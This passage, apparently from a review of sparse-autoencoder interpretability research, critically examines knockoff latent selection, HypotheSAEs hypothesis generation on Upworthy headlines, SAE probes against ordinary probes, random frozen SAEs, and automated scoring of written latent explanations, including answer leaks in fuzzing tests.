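W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its decoy|

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its decoy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have W at or above t. The method selects every latent with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which:

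(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.10.

The 10% guarantee depends on the quality of the decoys. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution, which reproduces their averages and correlations but not their sparsity. Latent 26371, which has the third-highest W, is zero on about 95% of the sentences. Its decoy mixes real activations with Gaussian noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, which an activation cannot be. The two columns are easy to tell apart, so the first condition fails. The actual false discovery rate may still be close to 10%, because a linear model depends largely on averages and correlations, but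 this is no longer guaranteed. One could check it by simulating labels that depend on a known set of latents and counting the false selections.

Choosing the 512 most active latents doesn't bias the test, because the choice doesn't use the labels. But it discards 98% of the latents and favours those that fire on almost everything. Of the ten latents with the highest W, seven fire on more than half of the sentences. A latent for the word "masterpiece" that reached an activation of 3 on 0.5% of sentences would have an average of 0.015, far below the lowest average among those ten (0.098). The test could therefore exclude such a latent even if it were an excellent sign of praise.

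Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold if its link to sentiment is too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences, or if a near-duplicate carries the same information, as could happen in the fMRI study.

The reported scores suggest that some of the unselected latents are informative. W was positive for 332 latents, so it was negative for at most 180. Uninformative latents should have positive and negative scores about equally often, so the surplus of at least 152 positive scores probably comes from informative latents. At a false discovery rate of 10%, only about 116 of the 129 selected latents are informative, so dozens of the unselected latents are probably informative too.

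Enkhbayar also calls the latents with the most negative scores actively misleading. But the method assumes that useless latents produce negative scores as often as positive ones, so we should expect a few strongly negative scores. Enkhbayar drew the decoys with a single random seed. A new draw would change some of the 129 and would probably put different latents at the bottom of the list.

Two further results are weaker than they look. The W scores of selected and unselected latents differ by a Cohen's d of 1.79, but Enkhbayar selected the latents for their high W. By the same formula, the top quarter of random, normally distributed numbers differs from the rest by about 2.7. Enkhbayar also reports an accuracy of 77.4%, but measured it on the same sentences used to fit the classifier, and attributes it in one place to the selected latents alone and in another to all 1,024 columns. With 1,024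 columns and 4,096 sentences, an ordinary linear fit without a penalty would get about 72% of random labels right. Testing the 129 latents on new sentences would be much more informative.

### From headline latents to written hypotheses

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) presented HypotheSAEs, a method that includes a test on separate data. They used headlines from Upworthy, a US media site known for attention-grabbing titles. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, had published the records of 32,487 experiments in which the site randomly showed visitors different versions of a headline and counted the clicks. Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each usable experiment, which gave about 14,000 pairs. The task was to predict which headline in each pair had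 the higher click rate.

An embedding model from OpenAI turns each headline into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Movva and colleagues trained two small TopK SAEs on these vectors, one with 256 latents (8 active at a time) and one with 32 (4 active), and pooled their 288 latents. Because the task concerns pairs, they subtracted each latent's activation on headline B from its activation on headline A, so activations of 2.0 on A and 0.5 on B give a value of 1.5. Both headlines advertise the same article, so latents for the article's subject mostly cancel out.

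LASSO, a regression that sets most weights to zero, selected the 20 latents that best predicted the winner on 8,800 training pairs. For each latent, the language model GPT-4o compared headlines that activated it strongly with those that activated it weakly, and wrote a short description of the difference, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description served as a hypothesis about what affects clicks.

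To test the hypotheses, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini marked which headlines in 4,400 held-out pairs fitted each description. A hypothesis passed if its weight in a regression with all 20 hypotheses differed significantly from zero (p < 0.0025). Upworthy sometimes reused headlines across experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure no headline appeared in both the training and held-out data.

They gave three other methods the same task:

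| Method | Hypotheses that passed, out of 20 | AUROC with all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 |
| NLParam: a network learns to predict clicks, and a language model names its units | 5 | 0.66 |
| HypoGeniC: a language model reads labelled examples and proposes hypotheses | 3 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic: an algorithm groups headlines into topics | 1 | 0.62 |

Headlines tended to get more clicks if they mentioned surprise, embarrassing situations or photographs, and fewer if they asked direct questions or mentioned environmental problems or projects that help a community. Each hypothesis was a weak predictor by itself, with an AUROC of at most 0.58. Adding all 15 to five hypotheses from an earlier study that had also used a language model raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

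HypotheSAEs also did fairly well on a test where the answer was known. Movva and colleagues gave Wikipedia articles a positive label if they belonged to any of five topics, which the method then had to recover. It identified two exactly, including episodes of The Simpsons, and described the other three too narrowly or too broadly.

Most of the search is cheap because the SAE computes every latent at once and the language model annotates only the final 20 descriptions. On congressional speeches, the whole procedure cost $1.29, compared with $11 for HypoGeniC and $70 for NLParam, even though the other two used a smaller sample.

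### What a written description loses

The held-out test checks only the descriptions of the latents, because it uses GPT-4o-mini's marks on the headlines rather than the latents' activations. A poor description will usually fail, which makes the test useful for learning about headlines. It is less useful for learning about the latents, because headlines that mention surprise may attract clicks even if the latent that suggested the idea responds to something narrower.

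Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how far a description can depart from its latent. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, with the outcome scored from 0 to 1. Then:

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is the precision or the recall with which the description matches the latent's firing, whichever is lower. The quantity q is the share of texts that don't fit the description or the share on which the latent doesn't fire, whichever is smaller.

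Suppose a latent fires on 50 of 1,000 headlines, its description fits 50, and 40 headlines are in both sets. Then m is 0.8, q is 0.95 and the limit is 0.21. Of the 15 headline hypotheses that passed, 14 had an absolute S of 0.16 or less. A latent with an S of 0.16 could therefore have a description unrelated to clicks, and m would have to exceed about 0.85 to rule this out.

The actual loss is probably far smaller in most cases, but the wording of the descriptions matters. On restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten descriptions for each of 20 latents. The best-matching descriptions explained 76% of the variance in star ratings, and the worst-matching explained 61%. One latent's best description, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", explained 10% of the variance by itself. Its worst description, a vague one about managers responding to a complaint,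 explained 0.3%.

A yes-or-no mark also discards the strength of the activation. Movva and colleagues measured how well they could predict the outcome at each stage of the method. For restaurant reviews, most of the loss came when written descriptions replaced activations, which lowered R² by 0.06. For congressional speeches, that step caused no loss. For headlines, the largest loss came earlier, when the SAE's latents replaced the original embeddings and AUROC fell by 0.08. A larger SAE did not help, perhaps because 14,000 pairs are too few to train one.

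### What else could drive the clicks

Upworthy assigned visitors at random, so a reliable difference in clicks must come from what the visitors saw. But random assignment doesn't show which property of the headline caused it. An editor who adds surprise to a headline may also make it longer, vaguer or more personal. The regression controls for overlap among the 20 hypotheses but not for properties outside the list, such as length.

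The image could also cause a difference in clicks. Matias and colleagues describe each variation as a "package" of a headline and an image, so the two headlines in a pair may have appeared with different images. Movva and colleagues describe no step that holds the image constant. Restricting the analysis to pairs with the same image would remove this confound. It would be even better to run new experiments with headlines that differ in only one property, similar to how Klotz and colleagues used edited bird photographs.

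The congressional speeches, which were used to predict the speaker's party, have a similar problem. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a significant predictor of a Republican speaker. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans held the majority and managed the Senate's schedule, so the phrase probably indicates the party in charge rather than a Republican way of speaking. Held-out data from the same two years would have the same confound, so a better test would use speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority.

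Chance also decides some of the winners. Suppose two headlines each get 3,000 views and both have a true click rate of 1.5%. Each will get about 45 clicks, but the counts will typically differ by seven or eight through luck, and the dataset will record one headline as the winner. No method can predict such results. Movva and colleagues don't estimate a noise ceiling like the one used for fMRI responses, so it is unclear how close an AUROC of 0.69 is to the best possible score. One could estimate this ceiling from the view and click counts in the archive.

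In 2024, Matias and colleagues found that randomisation had probably failed in some experiments between June 2013 and January 2014. The problem may have affected 7,004 experiments, or 22% of the total. Movva and colleagues removed the data from this period. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive* page, the problem did not materially change the findings of six earlier studies.

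Researchers can also deal with known confounds when they select latents. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that selection accounts for variables the researcher names. If length were one of these variables, the method would select latents that predict clicks among headlines of similar length. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) instead uses latents as readable measures of the confounding properties themselves. The first approach can correct only for confounds the researcher has thought of, while the second is limited to those that the SAE's latents capture.

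### Latents against ordinary probes

HypotheSAEs did better than three other methods of generating hypotheses, but SAEs have done poorly in a more basic comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tried to predict the answers from the activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

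Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse SAE probes, which for each task included only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They fitted these probes using logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The ordinary probes used the model's activity directly, with logistic regression or one of four other standard methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUROC on the test data, once with only ordinary probes available and once with SAE probes added. Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would have exaggerated its performance. Suppose 50 SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the limited size of the test set typically shifts each measured score by about 0.02 in either direction. If these errors are independent, the highest measured score will be about 0.845. That probe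 will seem better than an ordinary probe with a true AUROC of 0.83, although it is worse.

An SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They did not help when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, once with some training labels corrupted and once with different kinds of text for training and testing. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases.

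A latent can be narrower than its test results suggest. Latent 122774 identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. A researcher with only English data would have had no reason to doubt that the latent represented living rooms in general.

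The latents revealed some faults in the datasets. In a task to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Similar faults could affect work such as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the HypotheSAEs approach to detecting AI-written text. However, the SAE was not essential to finding this fault, since the ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

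A latent did have an advantage over logistic regression on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, a single latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, probably because a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the errors in its training labels.

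Weak baselines can also make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues trained SAE probes on each latent's highest activation across all tokens, and these probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes also combined information across tokens, using learned weights, the figure fell to 8.7%.

A simple explanation for these results is that an SAE's latents are computed from the model's activity, so they cannot contain more information than it does, and imperfect reconstruction suggests that they contain less. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept this explanation but argue that probing tests the wrong use of SAEs. Probing starts with a concept the researcher already knows and has labels for, but in the headline study the researcher knows only the outcome and wants to find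 concepts that predict it. An SAE offers a set of concepts to choose from, whereas an ordinary probe gives a score and a list of weights.

They add that errors matter less in discovery. If a latent misses half of the headlines that mention surprise, a detector based on it will fail, but a researcher can still read the strongest examples, write down the concept and test it on every headline. This is right for concepts that make it onto the list, since direct annotation exposes the false ones, but it does not help with concepts that are left off. A latent that misses half of its headlines has a weaker correlation with clicks, so LASSO may leave it out, and a concept that the SAE has absorbed into other latents may not appear at all. HypotheSAEs is therefore better suited to finding some of the properties that affect clicks than to showing that a given property has no effect.

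### SAEs with random frozen parts

Peng, Movva and colleagues assume that an SAE provides useful concepts because of what it learned in training. This assumption can be tested with three versions of an SAE that Korznikov and colleagues built, in which some weights are random and either frozen or restricted. In the first, the decoder directions are random and fixed. In the second, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder weights are random and fixed, and only the decoder and the activation thresholds are trained.

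The best frozen version scored close to a fully trained SAE on three measures. When a probe had to identify a concept from a single latent, the frozen version scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, where chance is 0.50. On interpretability, which measures how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, the frozen version scored 0.87 against 0.90. On a test that changes facts by editing latents, it scored 0.73 against 0.72. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that training found real features.

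Fully trained SAEs still scored significantly higher than frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and in all 30 on reconstruction, across two language models and several designs. The differences were often larger than the headline figures. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, for example, a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.81 on probing, compared with 0.76 for its best frozen version.

The three versions also differ greatly in how random they are. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version can still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31, the probing score fell only from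 0.66 to 0.64.

The version with a frozen encoder is the most relevant for linking latents to stimuli or behaviour, because the encoder determines when a latent fires. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn useful activation patterns. The frozen-encoder version of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.64 on probing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE, so about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance did not depend on training the encoder. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder version's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

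The size of the dictionary explains much of this. These SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, and the probing test used the best one for each concept. A strongly represented concept, such as the language of a text, affects activity along many directions, so some random latents will separate the classes fairly well. Held-out data and knockoffs guard against chance patterns in a sample, but they cannot remove these latents, because their association with the concept is real and will recur in new texts. Only a comparison with frozen or untrained SAEs shows how strong an association to expect without training.

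TopK SAEs recovered far more of the true features than the other designs in the tests with artificial data. They also came first on a benchmark with correlated features, where their directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. On real activity from Gemma-2-2B, however, frozen TopK SAEs again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. That goes too far, because if the tests on real activity cannot distinguish learned features from random ones, as they also argue, those tests cannot show that TopK has lost its advantage.

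HypotheSAEs uses TopK SAEs with only 288 latents for headlines, so a chance match is less likely than with 73,728 latents. Movva and colleagues did not compare these SAEs with frozen ones. Repeating the headline study with a frozen encoder would take few resources, and the number of hypotheses that passed the held-out test would show how much the discoveries depend on what the SAE learned.

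## Written explanations of language-model latents

HypotheSAEs used click data to select 20 latents, so only those needed written descriptions. An SAE trained on a language model can have a million latents, often with no labels or outcomes to narrow the list. Researchers therefore have language models write and score the descriptions. These scores are now the usual evidence that a latent is interpretable, and researchers also use them to compare SAE designs.

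### From neurons to latents

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, first tried this on single neurons. For each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, they gave GPT-4 some texts that activated the neuron, with the activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and most of the explanations predicted poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

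Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for explaining SAE latents, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It runs a model over 10 million tokens of web text and records when each latent fires. For each latent, it picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens and lists their activations. Llama 3.1 70B reads these passages and writes the explanation, for about $200 per million latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations were not much better, and both models did about as well as a person. The pipeline probably describes latents badly if they depend on much earlier text, because a 32-token passage leaves that text out.

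### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose the explanation is "the tight end position in American football" and the text is "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had", treated as six tokens. The latent's activations on them are 0, 4, 8, 0, 0 and 0.

Bills and colleagues score explanations by simulation. A scorer uses the explanation to predict an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. If the scorer predicts 8 for "tight" and "end" and 0 elsewhere, the score is 0.93. With the vaguer explanation "American football", it might predict 8 for every token except "had", and the score would fall to 0.29.

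In detection, the scorer judges only whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. It should answer yes for the Gronkowski text and no for one about a defensive end. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. It should accept marks on "tight end" and reject marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing because simulation is expensive. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations:

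| Score | Question for the scorer | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly does the latent fire on each token? | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Does the latent fire anywhere in this text? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the right ones? | $676 | 0.69 |

When an explanation's scores differ, the difference often indicates what is wrong with it. One latent was described as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but so many English texts contain one that the description didn't help it pick out the texts that activate the latent. The explanation of another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer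 could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which part of it would activate the latent.

### What the strongest examples hide

Bills and colleagues, and many researchers after them, based their explanations of a unit on the texts that activate it most strongly, but such explanations can be too narrow. For one latent, this method gave Paulo and colleagues a description of buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range of activations showed that the latent also fired on "buff" and the name "Buffy". The broader description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

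Sampling examples from the whole activation range can also make the pattern harder to see. For another latent, the strongest examples led to a description about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. A broader sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above chance. On average, though, broader samples gave better scores, particularly on texts that activated a latent weakly.

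A low score can therefore mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the explainer missed it. To separate these possibilities, Paulo and Belrose removed the explanation in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). They showed a judge five texts, four of which activated the latent to a similar degree, and asked which was the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the other four texts came from the top tenth of activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent correlated with theirs at 0.85.

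In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the latent. When four came from the top tenth of activations and the intruder came from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. Texts that activate a latent weakly therefore often differ in content from those that activate it strongly, so a label based only on the top examples may not cover the rest.

### Texts that fit the description but leave the latent silent

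Testing an explanation only on examples where the latent fires, whether strongly or weakly, misses texts that fit the explanation but don't make the latent fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations from Bills and colleagues by checking whether each neuron fires on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations that had scored best had high error rates.

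It is hard to tell whether a poor result on this kind of test is due to the explanation or the unit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by not writing an explanation. They collected 15 short texts that activated a latent, including the 10 strongest examples, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

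They sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B. They kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after shortening. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most five of the ten new texts, including 23 that fired on at most two.

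Ten texts per latent is a small sample. A latent that fires on 70% of such texts has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may be better than they look, though the 23 are much harder to explain by chance.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed texts that had failed to activate a latent with real activating examples and unrelated texts, without telling the raters which was which. Raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, against 83% of the real ones. The check shows that the latent is narrower than the concept a person would read into its examples. The latent isn't necessarily firing at random within that concept, because the model may respond to a difference that people miss.

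Absorption could produce these gaps, as when the "starts with S" latent failed to fire on "short". Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs have more absorption. The filters removed 51% of latents from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, so the averages describe the more common latents and those that need little context.

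Sensitivity matters in any study that uses a latent to measure something. If a latent for harmful requests fires on only half of them, counting its activations will underestimate how common such requests are.

### Descriptions from effects on the output

A latent's decoder direction affects what the model writes next, which can differ from the text that activates the latent. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a latent that fires on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely. The activating text and the promoted words together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based only on activating texts would omit the latent's effect on words about war.

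They tried two ways of describing the output side. The cheaper one uses the unembedding matrix W, which the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying it to a decoder direction v gives:

token scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

The model applies a rescaling called LayerNorm before this step. GPT-4o mini then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. The other method is to run the model on 32 random texts, set the latent to a high value, and record which tokens' scores change most.

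Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions against both the inputs that activate a latent and the latent's effect on the model's outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five texts that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model with the latent and, separately, with two others. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of outputs matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

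Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two worked best overall, and on Gemma-2-2B the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests. The best descriptions passed the output test about 66% of the time for SAEs trained on the residual stream, the activations each layer passes to the next.

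The input test is lenient, since a latent can pass by firing on only one of the five fitting texts and on none of the non-fitting ones. The test would therefore not detect the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found. The output descriptions are also limited, because they can only express what single tokens express. A latent that tracks position in a sentence, for example, may promote no particular words.

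Output descriptions can also help with latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents for which a public database had no activating texts, and built new texts from the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. These texts activated 62% of the latents from residual-stream SAEs, but only 9% of those from MLP-layer SAEs. In most successful cases, the start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. Such inputs are unlike ordinary text, so these latents may still do very little in normal use. Some latents seem dead only because of the texts a researcher used. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% failed to fire on text closer to the SAE's training data.

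### Reading a latent from its decoder direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a latent without seeing any text that activates it. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, they change the activity vector h at several positions in the prompt:

h′ = h + 0.2 × n × v

Here v is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and n is the average length of the original vectors at those positions. The later layers learn to turn this change into a written explanation. The training data were up to 48,000 latents with existing explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents.

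A judge model then compared the new explanations with Neuronpedia's for latents that were not in the training data. The best version used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at layer 16. Its explanations matched Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of latents that met the training data's quality standard, and for 56.1% under a stricter standard. The match rate was 80.5% for 200 latents from the start of the SAE's numbering, where its Matryoshka-style training puts the more general latents. Without training, the same model's explanations matched for less than 3% of latents in each group.

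The trained model also worked on a second SAE for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5% and 65.9%. For SAEs on smaller models, Meng and colleagues used a linear map to translate decoder directions into the large model's activity space. This method did slightly better than training the 1-billion-parameter model to explain its own latents, but worse than training the 4-billion-parameter model to explain its own. Agreement was much lower at late layers, at about 20 to 27% for most latents at layer 53 of the largest model.

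Agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations is a limited measure, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because those explanations come from top examples. Where the two explanations of a latent differ, either could be right. Neuronpedia's explanation of one latent was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's was "forever". The strongest activations were all on the word "forever". Scoring both sets of explanations by detection or fuzzing would show which set predicts activations better.

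The encoder determines when a latent fires, so an explanation based only on the decoder direction also can't describe where the latent fails to fire on inputs that contain its feature, as happens with absorption.

### Test items that give away the answer

An automatic score is only informative about an explanation if a scorer needs the explanation to achieve that score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia. The main sample covers 500 random latents from a GPT-2 SAE and 1,001 scoring runs. Each run has 20 short windows of text on which the latent fires and 5 on which it doesn't. A scorer that always answered yes would be right 80% of the time, so Chen used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two kinds of window and gives that scorer 0.5.

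The language-model scorers reached 0.838. A rule that ignored the explanation and the text, and only counted the marked tokens, reached 0.969.

The rule works because the software marks the two kinds of window differently. In an activating window, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's highest. The other windows have no activations to mark, so it marks n randomly chosen tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating windows, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold.

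Suppose the activating windows have 3.4 active tokens on average, so n is 4. A window with activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1 gets only two marks, because 2 and 1 are below the threshold of 3. Every non-activating window gets four marks, so answering no whenever a window has four marks is almost always right. In the real runs, non-activating windows averaged 3.6 marks and activating windows averaged 1.9.

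Chen's rule uses the value of n, which a scorer would not normally have. A version without n answers yes when a window has fewer marks than the most heavily marked window in the run. This version scored 0.905, and 0.902 in a preregistered test on 500 more latents, where the language models scored 0.844. The only other stored runs were 27 runs for 12 latents of Gemma-2-2B. On these, it was unclear whether the version without n had an advantage, although the rule that uses n again scored much higher (0.981 against 0.794).

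The position of the marks also reveals the answer. The software cuts each GPT-2 window so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. It also restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the random marks almost never fall on that token. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked scores 0.979. Centring also affects simulation, where predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. The current software from Paulo and colleagues no longer centres windows by default, but it always marks one particular position in non-activating windows, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978.

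The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. A fixed version of the scoring software gave the same marks and reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, so the reconstruction is probably right. Other tests may have similar cues. In the intruder test, Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in the intruder, and these scattered marks might identify it when real activations fall on neighbouring words. A detection test that shows windows without marks has no such cue.

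The data from Bills and colleagues have a different weakness. The dataset mixes each neuron's most activating texts with random ones but lists the five strongest first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it could not have exploited it. But the comparison shows that a simulation score can come largely from identifying which texts activate a neuron, with little skill at identifying which tokens do.

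### What the leak does to score levels

Chen tested whether the language models also relied on counting marks. He gave each non-activating window the marks of an activating one, so that counting could no longer help. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main scorers in the stored runs, changed by only 0.001. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had accepted activating windows 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, so it may have used position, but it was no longer available for a new test.

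Llama's scores therefore seem to depend little on the marks. A fuzzing score is still hard to interpret, because 0.838 is well above chance but well below the 0.969 that is possible without an explanation. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation, and if a shuffled explanation, taken from a different latent, fails to beat them all.

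Some scorers meet this standard on better data. Chen cut 64-token windows from web text at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added randomly chosen windows. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, simulated 49 latents. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Predicting the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B also did better with the right explanation than with a shuffled one (0.194 against 0.019), but it did not clearly beat predicting the best fixed position for each latent.

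The explanations thus give some information about when the latents fire, but not much, since a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11% of the variance in activation.

Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's stored windows. When Chen varied centring and length separately, shortening the window from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, while centring made almost no difference. Two studies with different window lengths could therefore report different scores for equally good explanations.

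### Why the rankings may survive

A cue that adds 0.1 to every latent's score doesn't change the ranking. A cue can make the ranking wrong only if the scorer uses it and it helps some latents or SAEs more than others.

Chen tested whether the cue had distorted the ranking of the 49 latents by ranking them once by Jev's score on the stored windows and once by its score on the new ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.73. The stored ranking correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with how well the middle-token rule did on each latent. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, this did not show that the cue had distorted the ranking.

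The test also did not show that the ranking was safe. When Chen deliberately added a position cue to some latents, the test detected nothing in 200 attempts. The cue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little to detect, and nobody yet knows whether the test would catch a serious distortion.

Only one published comparison of SAEs could be checked directly. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma-2-9B and 0.73 for one with 16,000. On Chen's reconstructed items, the counting rule did slightly worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed this gap. When Llama scored both SAEs again, removing the cue changed the gap by only 0.004, but the new scores did not reproduce the larger SAE's published advantage.

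### How much the settings matter

A different problem arises if rankings change whenever someone repeats the scoring. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored up to 267 latents at a time from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the explanation, or the wording of the explanation. Such a study would not reveal a cue that is present under every setting, so their results complement Chen's.

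They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the setting changes. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference to find. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

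| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

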